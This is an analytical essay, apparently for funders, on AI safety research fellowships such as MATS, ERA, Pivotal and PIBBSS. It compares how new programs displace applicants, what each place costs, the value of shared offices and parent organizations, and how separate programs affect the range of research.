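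The new program may also have added something if the 12 people who turned down MATS found mentors who suited them better. But a funder who judges it by the strength of its fellows will overestimate what it added.

### How good the next candidate is

Few of MATS's 2,200 applicants are ready replacements for people who turn down an offer. In summer 2026, streams ranked 189 people they would take. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list. A new program that attracted 15 of the 126 would probably do little harm, but one that attracted 80 would leave MATS to fill places with people no stream had ranked. Some of those unranked applicants may still be good, since a stream with two places has little reason to rank 20 people.

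The reserve also varies by subject. Streams ranked 75 people who had expressed interest in theory, and 36 of them got offers, which left 39 on the waiting list. For technical governance, streams ranked 25 people and 20 got offers, which left five. A new technical governance program could exhaust that reserve with five offers.

It is harder to say how much weaker the replacements are. SPAR tells applicants that its mentors often have more strong candidates than places, so the difference between the people they accept and reject can be small. According to a MATS (2026) overview of its selection data, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. If two applicants have similar scores, the one with the lower score could easily turn out to be the better fellow.

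That finding covers only people who got in, because mentors don't rate anyone else, and those people already have fairly similar applications. The same information could be much better at separating fellows from the average rejected applicant. So MATS may lose little by replacing a fellow with the next person on the list, but it may lose a good deal by going far down the list.

MATS's own record is somewhat reassuring. As the program grew, mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four cohorts before summer 2026. But the mentors changed between cohorts, and some may judge fellows against whoever they have supervised recently.

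People who know the program well disagree about how the quality of its participants has changed. One critic told Kidd that the median participant had become weaker over the last few cohorts, and that many fellows could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings and other measures of technical ability had consistently risen, and that many mentors now care mainly about how well someone carries out research. Ratings in the later selection data are flat, which supports neither a steady decline nor a steady improvement. They also can't settle the critic's main complaint, since a mentor may give a high rating to someone who does excellent experiments but has little interest in the reasons for them.

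### When a place stays empty

The chain of replacements works only if each program has another applicant it is willing to accept. Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite their low acceptance rates. These programs seem to have a minimum standard and leave places empty when too few applicants meet it. If one of them loses a fellow to a new program, it may not replace that person. In the invented example, if the smaller program could not fill its four vacancies, the new program's 20 places would add only 16 fellows.

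Competition for applicants may be worst in governance. Żurek identified about 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships. At least a few had unfilled places, which Żurek saw as a possible sign that suitable applicants were hard to find. MATS's short waiting list for technical governance is another possible sign. Funders should therefore worry more about a new governance program taking fellows from existing programs than about a new technical program doing so.

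At the same time, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes near misses, good candidates whom programs turn away for lack of room. Both can be true because a fellowship has to match particular people with particular mentors. A program can have an empty place with an interpretability mentor while turning away a good candidate in governance.

Late refusals can also leave a place empty. A replacement may need to give notice at work, arrange a visa and get to know the mentor's research, which is much harder two weeks before the start than two months before. Yeedrag's decision caused LASR Labs little disruption because it came before the final interview. A refusal after a team had formed would have left three people doing a project planned for four.

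Small programs have more trouble with refusals than MATS does. One missing fellow is less than 1% of a cohort of 120, but 4% of ERA's cohort of 24. MATS can also make a few more offers than it has places, expecting some people to decline. It may have done this in summer 2026, when it made 126 offers for about 120 places. A small program that tried this could end up with too many fellows for its mentors.

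Vacancies also tend to move toward programs with less prestige. If someone withdraws from MATS in the last month before it starts, MATS can quickly fill the place with someone from a smaller program, which then has even less time to find a replacement. The funder of a new program could see it fill every place without noticing that another program now has an unfilled one. Earlier or shared deadlines would help, but programs would have to coordinate to set them.

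### The value of a second admissions process

Programs that compete for applicants also give people more than one chance to get in. Żurek notes that even similar programs, such as Astra and MATS, may have different admission criteria. Yeedrag got an offer from Astra but not from MATS, despite full marks on the coding test the two programs shared.

This matters more now that MATS reviews applications centrally. In summer 2026, its first screen removed about 10% of applicants, and a second stage removed another 1,187 people, about 60% of those who remained. For empirical research, the second stage used a score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. AI models graded the applications against set criteria. Applicants whom the score undervalued lost the chance to be seen by all of the roughly 100 mentors. A separate program that reviews people differently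 could find some of them.

Most of the applicants MATS cut would probably not have interested its mentors. Even among those who reached the last stage, streams almost never ranked the people with the lowest scores. A ranked applicant had a higher score than an unranked one about 68% of the time, but that figure measures agreement with mentors' first impressions, not whether applicants go on to do good research.

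People whom MATS rejects can also apply again. Streams ranked 15.2% of MATS's returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some returning applicants had probably improved, and weaker ones may not have reapplied. A capable person whom MATS misses may therefore get in later, but a separate program could save them several months.

### Prestige

Strong candidates have good reason to prefer MATS, because employers value its name and its mentors' references. This advantage reinforces itself, because strong fellows attract strong mentors, who attract more applicants. Clay thinks MATS's prestige explains why so few of its fellows do another program afterwards.

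A smaller program therefore often gets people whom MATS rejected, people who did not apply to MATS, and people who prefer the smaller program's city or mentors. It may also train people who then move on to MATS. That can be useful, but it is awkward for a small program trying to raise money, because its best former fellows may be better known as MATS alumni.

Prestige has disadvantages for the flagship too. Kidd's critic argued that applicants increasingly adapt themselves to what MATS selects for, which makes its tests less informative. Results from the coding test offer some support for this. MATS found that, across three cohorts, people with higher scores were more likely to get in, but their mentors did not rate them more highly afterwards. Its overview recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. The mentor ratings again cover only people who got in, so the test may still have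 kept out some applicants who could not code well enough.

One argument for new programs is that their lack of prestige attracts people who are willing to take risks. Someone who gives up a safe credential to join an unknown program may be more likely to start an organization or work on an unfashionable idea. This is plausible for a fellow who turned down MATS, but much less so for one who had no other offer. Applying also takes little courage when people apply to seven programs at once. An organizer who makes this argument should be able to say how many fellows had offers from better-known programs, and which programs those were.

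MATS itself was once the risky choice. It accepted a third of applicants to its summer 2022 cohort, and Kidd's critic thinks the early fellows contributed more to the field than recent ones. But those fellows also joined a much smaller field, with fewer people working on each problem, so it's hard to know how much of their success came from their attitude to risk. Any new program that does well will also become prestigious and start to attract more cautious applicants.

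## What an extra place costs in a large and a small program

A new program that finds its own mentors and fellows also needs its own staff, office and application system, which MATS already has. These make up most of a program's *fixed cost*, the money it spends regardless of how many fellows it takes. Its *marginal cost* is the extra money it spends to take one more fellow. Expanding MATS mostly adds marginal costs, while opening a new program adds both kinds.

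Funders sometimes pay for running costs and cohorts separately. When its cohorts had 60 fellows, MATS reported on a fundraising page a grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for twelve months of running costs. The grant did not cover another cohort, so MATS had to raise that money separately.

### What each program has to provide

- Leadership. A program with 25 fellows needs a director just as one with 120 does. James Fox advertised for a chief executive of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several programs share, at £95,000 to £125,000 a year.
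- Selection. Someone has to write the forms, set the tests and read the applications. This work depends on the number of applicants, and a small program can easily have 30 for each place.
- Legal status and visas. A program needs a legal entity, contracts and often immigration advice. MATS now has a British company as well as its American charity.
- Housing and an office. The cost rises with the number of fellows, but a lease usually runs all year and a cohort lasts about three months.
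- Research managers. In MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), the salary is $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London. A larger cohort needs more of them, though a small program may have to hire a whole manager when it needs half of one.
- Fundraising and alumni work. The number of alumni who might want career advice grows every year, even if cohorts stay the same size.

### What MATS's $40,800 covers

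When Kidd asked for donations for 2026, he put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. He gave no breakdown, but for summer 2026 MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. That leaves $13,800 for twelve weeks of housing, meals and travel, or $1,150 a week, and probably little or nothing for staff. The $40,800 is also too little to cover the long extensions that most fellows do, so a donor who gives that amount is probably paying only for the main program. Other funders have to cover the rest.

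The figure is going out of date because MATS has raised its funding for each fellow. In autumn 2026, it offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. For winter 2027, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing. A technical fellow who used the whole computing budget would cost about $62,000 over twelve weeks, before housing. Many fellows will use less computing, and those in governance may need hardly any.

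The cost of each extra MATS fellow has risen as the program has grown. Private donors paid for 8.5 extra fellows in winter 2023–24 at $22,400 each. MATS then asked for $24,400 per fellow for summer 2024, and Kidd asked for $35,000 for summer 2025. Some of the increase pays for better terms, but there is no sign that growth has made each extra fellow cheaper.

Donations give a rough idea of the full cost per fellow. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, when MATS was taking roughly 200 fellows a year. That comes to about $104,000 per fellow, including staff, offices and extensions. Some of the money was probably for growth in 2026, so the true average may be lower.

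But MATS's list may leave out some spending on fellows. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2025) records $2.32 million for research projects in the winter 2024–25 cohort, paid to an organization called AI Safety Support. MATS's list has no matching amount. Good Ventures' *MATS Research* (2024) records another $660,000 for the same cohort's research expenses. Together, the grants come to about $38,700 for each of the 77 fellows, more than Kidd was asking for a whole extra place the following summer.

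### What smaller programs cost

ERA offers the best comparison because one grant paid for whole programs. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* (2025) records a grant of £1,876,458, about $2.34 million, for two fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance. It does not give the number of fellows. The grant comes to $48,800 per fellow if each fellowship had 24, as ERA did in summer 2026, or $39,100 if each had 30. Part of the money went to the conference, so the amount spent per fellow would be lower than these figures at those sizes. ERA's full cost per fellow could still be higher if other donors contributed.

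ERA therefore seems to provide a place, fixed costs included, for about as much as MATS asks for one more fellow. But the average MATS fellow stays for about thirty weeks, counting extensions, so MATS's $104,000 comes to about $3,500 a week. ERA's $48,800 for a ten-week program comes to about $4,900 a week. Both figures are rough, but they show that a shorter program can cost less per place and still cost more per week.

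The figures for other programs are less complete. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010. Stipends for 21 participants would use up the entire grant at the £11,000 rate LASR offered for summer 2026, so the grant probably covered only part of LASR's costs. Dividing it by the size of a cohort would greatly understate the cost per place.

Pivotal pays fellows £6,000 for nine weeks, or £8,000 for senior fellows. It also covers travel and weekday meals, and adds £2,000 toward housing for fellows who don't live in London. At $1.30 to the pound, an ordinary fellow's stipend is roughly $870 a week. MATS's summer stipend was about $1,250 a week, plus housing.

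The ARENA course has no individual mentors, so its costs are a guide to the cost of teaching a group. ARENA covers travel and accommodation for four to five weeks but pays no stipend. A reader linked its fourth round, with 33 participants, to a grant of £245,895. Open Philanthropy later gave £845,790, which apparently paid for the September 2025 round of 27 participants and the January 2026 round of 29. The estimate below assumes that this grant covered three rounds of 28 participants each.

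SPAR has no comparable figure. Kairos (2026) says SPAR's marginal cost is low, but Kairos's $50 million in new funding also pays for workshops, university groups and an incubator over two years. AI Safety Camp has more specific figures. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen asked for $70,000 to run 35 projects, on top of about $21,000 left over from earlier rounds. With $300,000, the camp could run 40 projects and offer stipends of $1,000 to $1,500 to more than 150 people.

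| Program | Length | Cost per person | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, one more fellow | 12 weeks | $40,800 | Probably the main program without staff |
| MATS, 2025 donations | About 30 weeks with extensions | $104,000 | Staff, extensions and some money for growth |
| ERA | 10 weeks | $39,100–$48,800 | Fixed costs and a conference |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | $7,800–$13,000 | Stipend and any housing money only |
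| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | $9,700–$12,300 | Teaching, travel and accommodation |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, remote | $700, or $2,100 with stipends | Organizers' pay and running costs |

AI Safety Camp's low cost depended partly on low pay. In the $40,000 version of its budget, two organizers would have received $30,500 each. For the next edition, the camp sought up to $126,000 for basic costs alone.

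### Adding 120 places

Suppose a funder wants 120 more places and every program has the same marginal cost of $40,800 per place. The fixed costs of the new programs are made up for this example.

| Option | Added fixed cost | Total cost | Cost per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 120 places to the flagship | $0 | $4.896 million | $40,800 |
| Open four programs of 30, each with a $1 million fixed cost | $4 million | $8.896 million | About $74,100 |
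| Open four programs of 30, each with a $250,000 fixed cost | $1 million | $5.896 million | About $49,100 |

At the higher fixed cost, the funder spends an extra $4 million, which would have paid for another 98 places at the flagship. At the lower fixed cost, the funder spends an extra $1 million, which would have paid for another 24.

A fixed cost of $1 million looks high compared with ERA's grant. A program with that fixed cost would spend $2.22 million on one cohort of 30, while ERA received $2.34 million for two fellowships and a conference. But a fixed cost of $250,000 looks low for a program that does everything itself. A director at the bottom of LISA's advertised salary range and one research manager at the bottom of MATS's London range would together cost £180,000, or about $234,000. That would leave about $16,000 for legal work, recruitment and an office, so the program would have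 to share some of these with other organizations.

### Which assumptions decide the result

The cost per place depends heavily on how many fellows share the fixed cost. If each of the four programs ran two cohorts of 30 a year for the same $1 million in fixed costs, the cost per place would fall from $74,100 to about $57,500. A funder should worry more about a small program that runs once a year than about one that uses its staff all year.

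The new programs may also have a lower marginal cost. With a fixed cost of $250,000 and one cohort of 30, a program matches the flagship's $40,800 if its marginal cost is about $32,500, a fifth lower. A London program with Pivotal's terms could probably reach that, though its fellows would get less money and fewer weeks. With a fixed cost of $1 million, the marginal cost would have to fall to about $7,500, which is less than ARENA seems to spend per participant, even though ARENA pays no stipends.

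The table also assumes the flagship can add 120 places without any new fixed costs. If it needed 15 more managers and operations staff at $150,000 each, beyond the research managers any program would need, its cost would rise to about $59,600 a place. The four lean programs would then be cheaper.

Finally, the comparison depends on how many of the new places are additional rather than displacing others. If every place in the new programs is additional, then at $74,100 a place they cost less per additional place than the flagship only if fewer than 55% of the flagship's new places are additional. At $49,100, the threshold is 83%. So a funder needs strong evidence of new mentors to justify four expensive organizations, but much weaker evidence to justify four lean ones. If MATS can't find good mentors for another 98 fellows, the $4 million saving can't fund those places.

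### How a large program gets more expensive

MATS's staff has grown faster than its intake. When it ran two cohorts of about 60 fellows each year, it had eight full-time staff, or one for every 15 fellows. By May 2026, according to MATS's *Head of People* (2026), it had about 45 staff and planned to have more than 90 within a year. With about 300 fellows a year, that was one staff member for every seven fellows. With 90 staff, MATS would need to take about 600 fellows a year to keep that ratio.

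Some of these people provide what the earlier program did not, such as fuller research management, longer extensions and the residency. Others are needed because the organization is large. MATS was hiring its first head of people, at $160,000 to $240,000 in Berkeley, along with a recruiting lead and a chief operating officer to oversee the operations teams. Senior research managers each lead one to four others. A program with five staff can do without most of these roles. But MATS won't have to build a personnel department again for its next 100 fellows, so later growth should cost less.

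Housing and office space could also become harder to find. If MATS brings 120 people to Berkeley and London for the same summer, it may have to pay more for the last rooms than for the first. Spreading fellows over three cohorts a year helps, because more people can use the same rooms.

Salaries are higher in the Bay Area too. Kairos offers its generalist staff $105,000 to $145,000 in most places and up to $200,000 in the Bay Area. But a separate program in Berkeley would face the same prices, and MATS could open a branch somewhere cheaper, so the difference is mainly due to location, not program size. At $1.30 to the pound, MATS's research managers in London earn only about 6% to 15% less than those in Berkeley.

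Remote programs save much more, since they don't need housing or an office and can often do without stipends. They are less suitable for people who need to work full time or want to meet possible employers and co-founders. Kairos also plans to spend more on SPAR. It wants to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors, and to be less strict about limiting variable costs such as computing.

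### Sharing a building

A nine-week program that ran once a year and leased its own office would pay for 43 weeks when it had no fellows. LISA, a shared office in London, lets programs avoid this. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, says the office opened in September 2023 and housed ARENA, MATS's extension, Apollo Research and other organizations. Kidd, who heads the flagship, was on the founding team of LISA, which now makes smaller programs cheaper to run. In 2026 ARENA used the office in January and early February, Pivotal in July and August, and LASR Labs from late July to mid-October.

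A shared office can also reduce the number of staff a program needs. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight wrote that one of MATS's early extensions would not have been possible without LISA, since MATS had only one team member in London. LISA chose to publish the testimonial, but the staffing figure makes it believable. During the next extension, in 2024, MATS started a weekly series of short talks and then handed it to LISA's team. MATS also found London easier for visas, because foreign researchers could stay for up to six months, compared with about three in the United States.

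Sharing LISA's office created some extra work because LISA billed each extension fellow separately, which MATS found a burden for everyone involved. About 17% of the fellows who signed up for LISA used it little or not at all. A single bill for each program, based on the desks its fellows use, would reduce both problems.

The funder still pays for the building. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space* records £640,000 over two years, and Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records another £1,268,000 for general support. If these grants let LISA charge programs less than their desks cost, Pivotal's budget will understate the program's cost, and a funder comparing it with MATS should add a share of LISA's grants.

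### Sharing a parent organization

One organization can run several programs with a single leadership team, set of accounts and fundraising effort, and each program can keep its own mentors and format. Kairos began by running two existing programs, SPAR and one for people who organize AI safety groups. In January 2026 it still had only three staff while supporting hundreds of people.

If a parent organization could halve the fixed costs of the four new programs in the example, the cost per place would fall from $74,100 to about $57,500 with the higher fixed cost, and from $49,100 to about $45,000 with the lower one. The saving is large only if the separate programs would have had high fixed costs.

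A parent organization can also grow large and have the same problems as MATS. Kairos has grown to 12 staff, expects to have 18 by the end of 2026 and is building several new teams. One reader warned it against growing too quickly and taking on too many projects whose success is hard to judge.

A new program can get much of the same benefit from a *fiscal sponsor*, an existing charity that receives donations and handles legal and financial work on its behalf. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative sponsored MATS until 2024, so MATS didn't have to pay for all of its own administration in its first years. Kairos plans to open an incubator in early 2027 that would make new nonprofit projects easier to run. A program that starts with this kind of help can become independent later, when it has enough fellows to spread the extra cost across.

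### Relying on one organization

If one program provides most of the places, a legal dispute, a change of leadership or a serious mistake there can affect most of the field's new researchers at once. Restarting a program after it closes is also expensive. Ellen argued that if AI Safety Camp closed, its organizers would take other jobs, and rebuilding it from scratch would cost more than keeping it going. He was raising money for the camp, but the same would be true of any program that depends on experienced staff and mentors who trust them.

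An invented example shows roughly what other programs are worth as a backup to MATS. Suppose MATS has a 5% chance each year of losing its whole intake of 300 fellows, an expected loss of 15 places a year. If other programs could take in a third of those fellows and their mentors, they would save an average of five places a year, worth $204,000 at $40,800 each. That would nearly cover the fixed cost of one lean program, but not of four expensive ones.

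Separate programs are a weaker backup for one another if they depend on the same funder. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Coefficient recommends, provided about $20.0 million of the $20.9 million MATS received in 2025. Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient's grants for training and field-building, lists MATS, Constellation and LISA among her team's biggest grantees. Coefficient has also funded ERA, LASR Labs, ARENA and Kairos. A change in Coefficient's priorities could therefore hurt MATS and its likely replacements in the same year. Sharing an office creates a similar risk, since Pivotal, LASR Labs and ARENA would all need somewhere else to work if LISA closed.

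Programs without a large funder can struggle to raise enough money. AI Safety Camp raised about $45,000 of the $300,000 it sought for its eleventh edition, just above the minimum for a full program. To protect the field against the loss of MATS, a foundation other than Coefficient Giving could do more by guaranteeing a program like this several years of income than by paying for a small part of one that Coefficient already supports.

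## Whether separate programs widen the range of research

A second program can also protect the field if the people who run MATS misjudge which research matters, a mistake that would affect a large share of the field's newcomers. At MATS, one group of advisors rates prospective mentors, one central review removes most applicants, and many fellows hope to work for the same few employers. All of this could push a cohort of 120 toward similar work.

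But a large program can also cover a wide range of research. With 100 mentors, MATS has room for subjects that a program with eight mentors would have to leave out, and it already accepts some lower-rated mentors to add variety. Several small programs could easily all choose the same popular subject.

### How employers affect what fellows study

In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 44% of fellows worked on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations of what AI systems can do, and 17% on oversight and control. Another 8% worked on the theory of agents and 3% on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system behaves. When MATS asked the fellows which organizations should come to its career fair, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

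Akash, who works in AI policy, doubted that most fellows could do the most good at these companies. Kidd replied that most of the cohort worked on subjects in which the companies had leading teams. Akash thought the influence ran both ways, since people also choose subjects because they want a job at a company that works on them.

Mentors in that cohort rated how committed each fellow was to reducing the risks of AI. Of the fellows rated 5 out of 10 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a leading AI company, compared with 27% of those rated higher. Kidd thought company mentors were probably both stricter judges and more likely to have less committed fellows. But the median rating was 8, and only 3.7% of the alumni who answered a survey said they worked on making AI more capable. Few fellows therefore seem to have left safety work to make AI more capable, but the rest may still have crowded into the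 kinds of safety work that companies hire for.

In one summer 2026 stream, for example, the mentors share an application and often supervise projects together, and MATS says its fellows often go on to Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. The shared application lets applicants reach many mentors at once, but this arrangement may also lead the mentors to agree on what a good applicant looks like.

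A separate program doesn't remove this pressure if its fellows want the same jobs. A LASR Labs fellow who hopes to join Anthropic has much the same reason as a MATS fellow to choose a project Anthropic will like.

### The dispute over what MATS selects for

Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that the field gives too little status to people who start organizations. Many of the comments on the post were about MATS. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone told Kidd that the median participant had become weaker. Lightcone runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared.

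Habryka guessed that mentors' ratings had risen because more mentors wanted machine-learning skill and little else. The employers with the most money are hiring machine-learning researchers, so a program that supplies such researchers will attract applicants who want those jobs. Habryka thought this would produce people who carry out other people's plans, but the field also needs people who can lead organizations and decide what to work on.

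Kidd accepted much of this description. He said mentors' priorities had changed because MATS had moved from theoretical mentors toward empirical ones, and he considered this an improvement. He also thought, without giving counts, that the number of fellows who could connect theory with experiments had grown even though their share had fallen. He attributed this growth to MATS considering the variety of research when it chooses mentors.

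Kidd and Habryka therefore agree about the direction of the change and mainly disagree about whether the change is good. Some of this disagreement may fade, because Kidd expects mentors to care more about strategy again as AI takes over more of the experimental work.

Another commenter, who attended the fourth and eighth MATS programs, remembered fewer people in the eighth who impressed them a lot, but also fewer who were very weak. This is one person's memory of two cohorts, but it is what you would expect if selection had become stricter about a few skills. Stricter selection of this kind removes weak applicants along with some unusual ones who would have done very well. A funder who wants new lines of research might prefer a program that accepts more of both kinds of applicant.

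### Why short programs favor safe projects

A third participant in the dispute, a MATS mentor, cared less about whether fellows worry about catastrophe than about whether they want to understand how intelligence works. The mentor thought most projects at a recent MATS poster session seemed shallow, but admitted to having taken only a quick look.

The mentor blamed fellows' incentives. Even if a mentor wants a fellow to spend three months thinking, the fellow's career will benefit more from a project that other people can easily understand and judge. The mentor had spent most of a 2017 internship thinking about AI safety and had written some blog posts. The internship seemed to help later, though the mentor found it hard to say how much. For a recent cohort, the mentor chose fellows who seemed happy to work the same way, but did not yet know how that would turn out.

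MATS's *Richard Ngo* describes a stream whose fellows can work on almost anything, as long as they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of it. One recent project treated a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game, with partly conflicting interests. One applicant with no PhD and no coding experience had looked for a stream like this and found it very hard to get a mentor with time for open-ended thinking.

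Starting another short program would not solve this problem. Most Pivotal fellows finish a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages in nine weeks, and each LASR Labs team writes a paper. Extensions give MATS fellows more time, but fellows have to apply for them during the main program, when they most need results to show. A program could encourage more ambitious theory by promising a year of funding at the start and judging fellows on their reasoning instead of on a finished paper. MATS could also do this in a few of its streams.

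### When one committee decides

In the same discussion, another critic accused MATS of removing nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems and replacing them with people who worked on easy ones. Kidd said this referred to two mentors. He thought both did important research and called removing them a tough decision. MATS had consulted its selection committee, which included experts in the mentors' field, and considered feedback from past fellows. One of the two mentors seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow to train.

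The critic confirmed that Kidd had the right two people in mind and called MATS the best-run organization they had encountered. But the critic still thought that Kidd was responsible for deciding which research mattered and that relying on a committee was no excuse.

The decision depended partly on how the two people mentored, so it is weak evidence that MATS is prejudiced against their subject. But it does show how a small subject can nearly disappear from a large program after two rejections. Both mentors had somewhere else to go because PIBBSS, the separate fellowship for people from other academic fields, had judged them differently and given them a lot of support.

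A single committee can also correct an imbalance quickly, whereas ten separate programs would each have to decide to change. In winter 2023–24, 44% of MATS fellows worked on interpretability. A year later, only 7 of the 38 mentors MATS chose were in that field. One commenter who had worried about how much of MATS's work was on interpretability thought better of the program after this change.

### How MATS has broadened

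In 2024 Akash argued that MATS should give governance much more weight and move closer to the mix at ERA, where about two-thirds of fellows were working on governance or technical governance. Kidd replied mainly that MATS could not find enough governance mentors. He added that some of MATS's technical work, such as evaluations of dangerous capabilities, also helped policymakers.

MATS has since expanded in this area. It had four governance mentors in summer 2024. For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 11 governance streams. It lists 56 streams in total, many of them in more than one track. The last column below divides each stream equally among its tracks, so a stream in two tracks counts as half a stream in each.

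| Track | Streams listed | Of these, also in another track | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 34 | 13 | 49% |
| Policy and governance | 11 | 3 | 17% |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 7 | 10% |
| Founding and field-building | 6 | 3 | 8% |
| Theory | 6 | 4 | 7% |
| Systems security | 4 | 2 | 5% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 4 | 3 | 4% |

Streams differ in size, so these figures are not shares of fellows, but they do show that MATS now covers much more than machine-learning experiments. MATS has also widened its pool of applicants, inviting researchers with no machine-learning experience and policy professionals with backgrounds in areas such as national security and US-China relations to apply for autumn 2026. Habryka now mentors in both the founding and strategy tracks.

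The critics still have a point about theory. MATS describes its theory track as a bet that scaling up current experimental methods will not answer some of the hardest questions in alignment, but four of the track's six streams are also in the empirical track. Only Ngo's stream and the Alignment Research Center's are listed under theory alone. Seven of the nine biosecurity streams are also in the empirical track, so a new track may partly apply familiar methods to a new subject.

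ERA put governance at the center of its program before MATS had many governance mentors. So a separate program can take up a subject several years before MATS does. A new governance program today would add less to the range of research than it would have in 2023.

### What specialized programs support

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, is the clearest example of a program that does something MATS does not. Kidd gave it $25,000 and explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). He judged that about half of the technical research at MATS was basic and half applied. PIBBSS mainly supported basic research that was unlikely to succeed but might matter a great deal if the more practical approaches to AI safety fail.

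Kidd also thought MATS was a poor place to train people who connect abstract theory with experiments and sometimes start new fields. He believed they need 12 to 24 months, while MATS then offered ten weeks and an optional four-month extension. MATS also chose fellows to suit its mentors' plans, so it didn't suit someone with an unusual idea of their own. Few organizations were hiring researchers who connect theory with experiments, though some who succeeded had gone on to build teams and organizations.

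He gave three examples of academics whom PIBBSS had helped move into AI safety. Adam Shai used *computational mechanics*, a mathematical theory of how systems store information about their past, to study what happens inside AI models. Martín Soto worked on decision theory. Gabriel Weil worked on using the law of damages to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

Shai now mentors at MATS with Paul Riechers, in both the empirical and theory tracks. So PIBBSS supported an unusual idea early, and MATS, the larger program, then gave it more people. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until 2024, wanted it to take ideas that are hard to explain and develop them until they have enough evidence to persuade other researchers. She also said Shai's work was already fairly mature when PIBBSS took it on, so PIBBSS deserves only part of the credit.

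A specialized program can also become less distinctive. Kidd worried that PIBBSS was moving toward mainstream interpretability, which might be easier to fund. Ammann replied that she had not been entirely happy with the research from the program's first two years and had concluded that theorists need to test their ideas on real systems. She wanted 10% to 15% of fellows to do machine-learning experiments and said she would start to worry if the share rose above 20%.

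Lucas Teixeira, who had become research director, preferred work that gets quick feedback from current AI systems. A commenter, Adam Scholl, asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted people like Darwin or Shannon, whose methods looked very different. Teixeira thought it would. He pointed out that a committee and the individual mentors choose the summer fellows, so selection doesn't depend only on his taste.

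An interpretability researcher who had mentored at PIBBSS argued that even its interpretability work could differ from MATS's. A program that selects only the top applicants by standard measures will probably miss many people with unusual backgrounds, some of whom PIBBSS could accept. The results look respectable so far. In its retrospective on the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS quoted a mentor who called one result "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". That is good work from someone changing fields, but if the methods were standard, it added little to the range of research.

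Governance programs also differ from MATS in their mix of fellows. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a summer in Washington when every fellow worked on AI governance, some on topics entirely new to them. At MATS, governance fellows are a minority in a mostly technical program.

ERA's governance fellows include people with experience that is rare among machine-learning researchers. *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists Aytunç İlhan, who had worked on technology strategy at NATO and then for the chip-equipment maker ASML, and whose project was about governing AI chips. MATS might well admit someone like this today, so the case for ERA depends on whether its mentors and other fellows are more useful to such a person than those at MATS.

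### Comparing programs by their project lists

To compare programs for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg collected the public lists of projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp in December 2026 and labeled each entry with one or more research themes. Garg had spent several months applying for AI safety research jobs, mostly without success, and had read many project descriptions. Garg sees every fellowship project as a bet by experienced researchers on what newcomers should learn.

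Comparing the programs' public lists is a good way to find subjects that several programs neglect, but the entries are not equivalent. MATS lists streams, which can contain many projects, while SPAR lists individual projects. Counting every entry once therefore gives too much weight to SPAR, whose 137 projects in spring 2026 include many part-time ones. The lists also show what mentors offered, and some offers attract no suitable fellow.

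Labelling projects by theme is also difficult because one project can fit several themes. SPAR lists a project on detecting deceptive intentions inside AI models under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. An analyst can count it as one project in each theme or as a third of a project in each, and each theme's share of projects will depend on the choice. Two people may also label the same project differently, so a second person should label a sample to check for this.

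Garg's four programs do not include GovAI, ERA or PIBBSS, which are the programs most likely to cover what those four miss. A funder should include them before concluding that the field neglects governance or theory.

### A measure of range

Once every project has a theme, a funder can summarize the range with the *effective number of themes*, a measure that ecologists also use to count species. If p is the share of fellows working on a theme, the formula is:

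effective number = 1 / Σp²

To calculate a program's effective number of themes, you square each theme's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result equals the number of themes when all shares are equal, and falls when one theme dominates. For example, a program with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has squares of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so its effective number is 1 / 0.38, or 2.63.

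Four programs that each have those shares also have a combined effective number of 2.63, because their combined shares are the same. Four equal-sized programs that each cover a different theme have a combined effective number of 4, even though each one is completely specialized. So a funder should calculate the number for all programs together.

Suppose MATS has 120 fellows with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a funder wants to pay for 24 more places somewhere.

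| Where the 24 places go | Fellows in each theme | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60, 36, 24 | 2.63 |
| All three themes, in the same shares | 72, 43.2, 28.8 | 2.63 |
| The largest theme | 84, 36, 24 | 2.32 |
| A new theme | 60, 36, 24, 24 | 3.43 |

The results are the same whether MATS or a new program provides the places. A new program on the most popular subject would narrow the range of research, and a new track at MATS could widen it. One commenter on Kidd's post about founders similarly argued that the value of starting an organization comes from doing something new, so there is little reason to found a fifth evaluations company.

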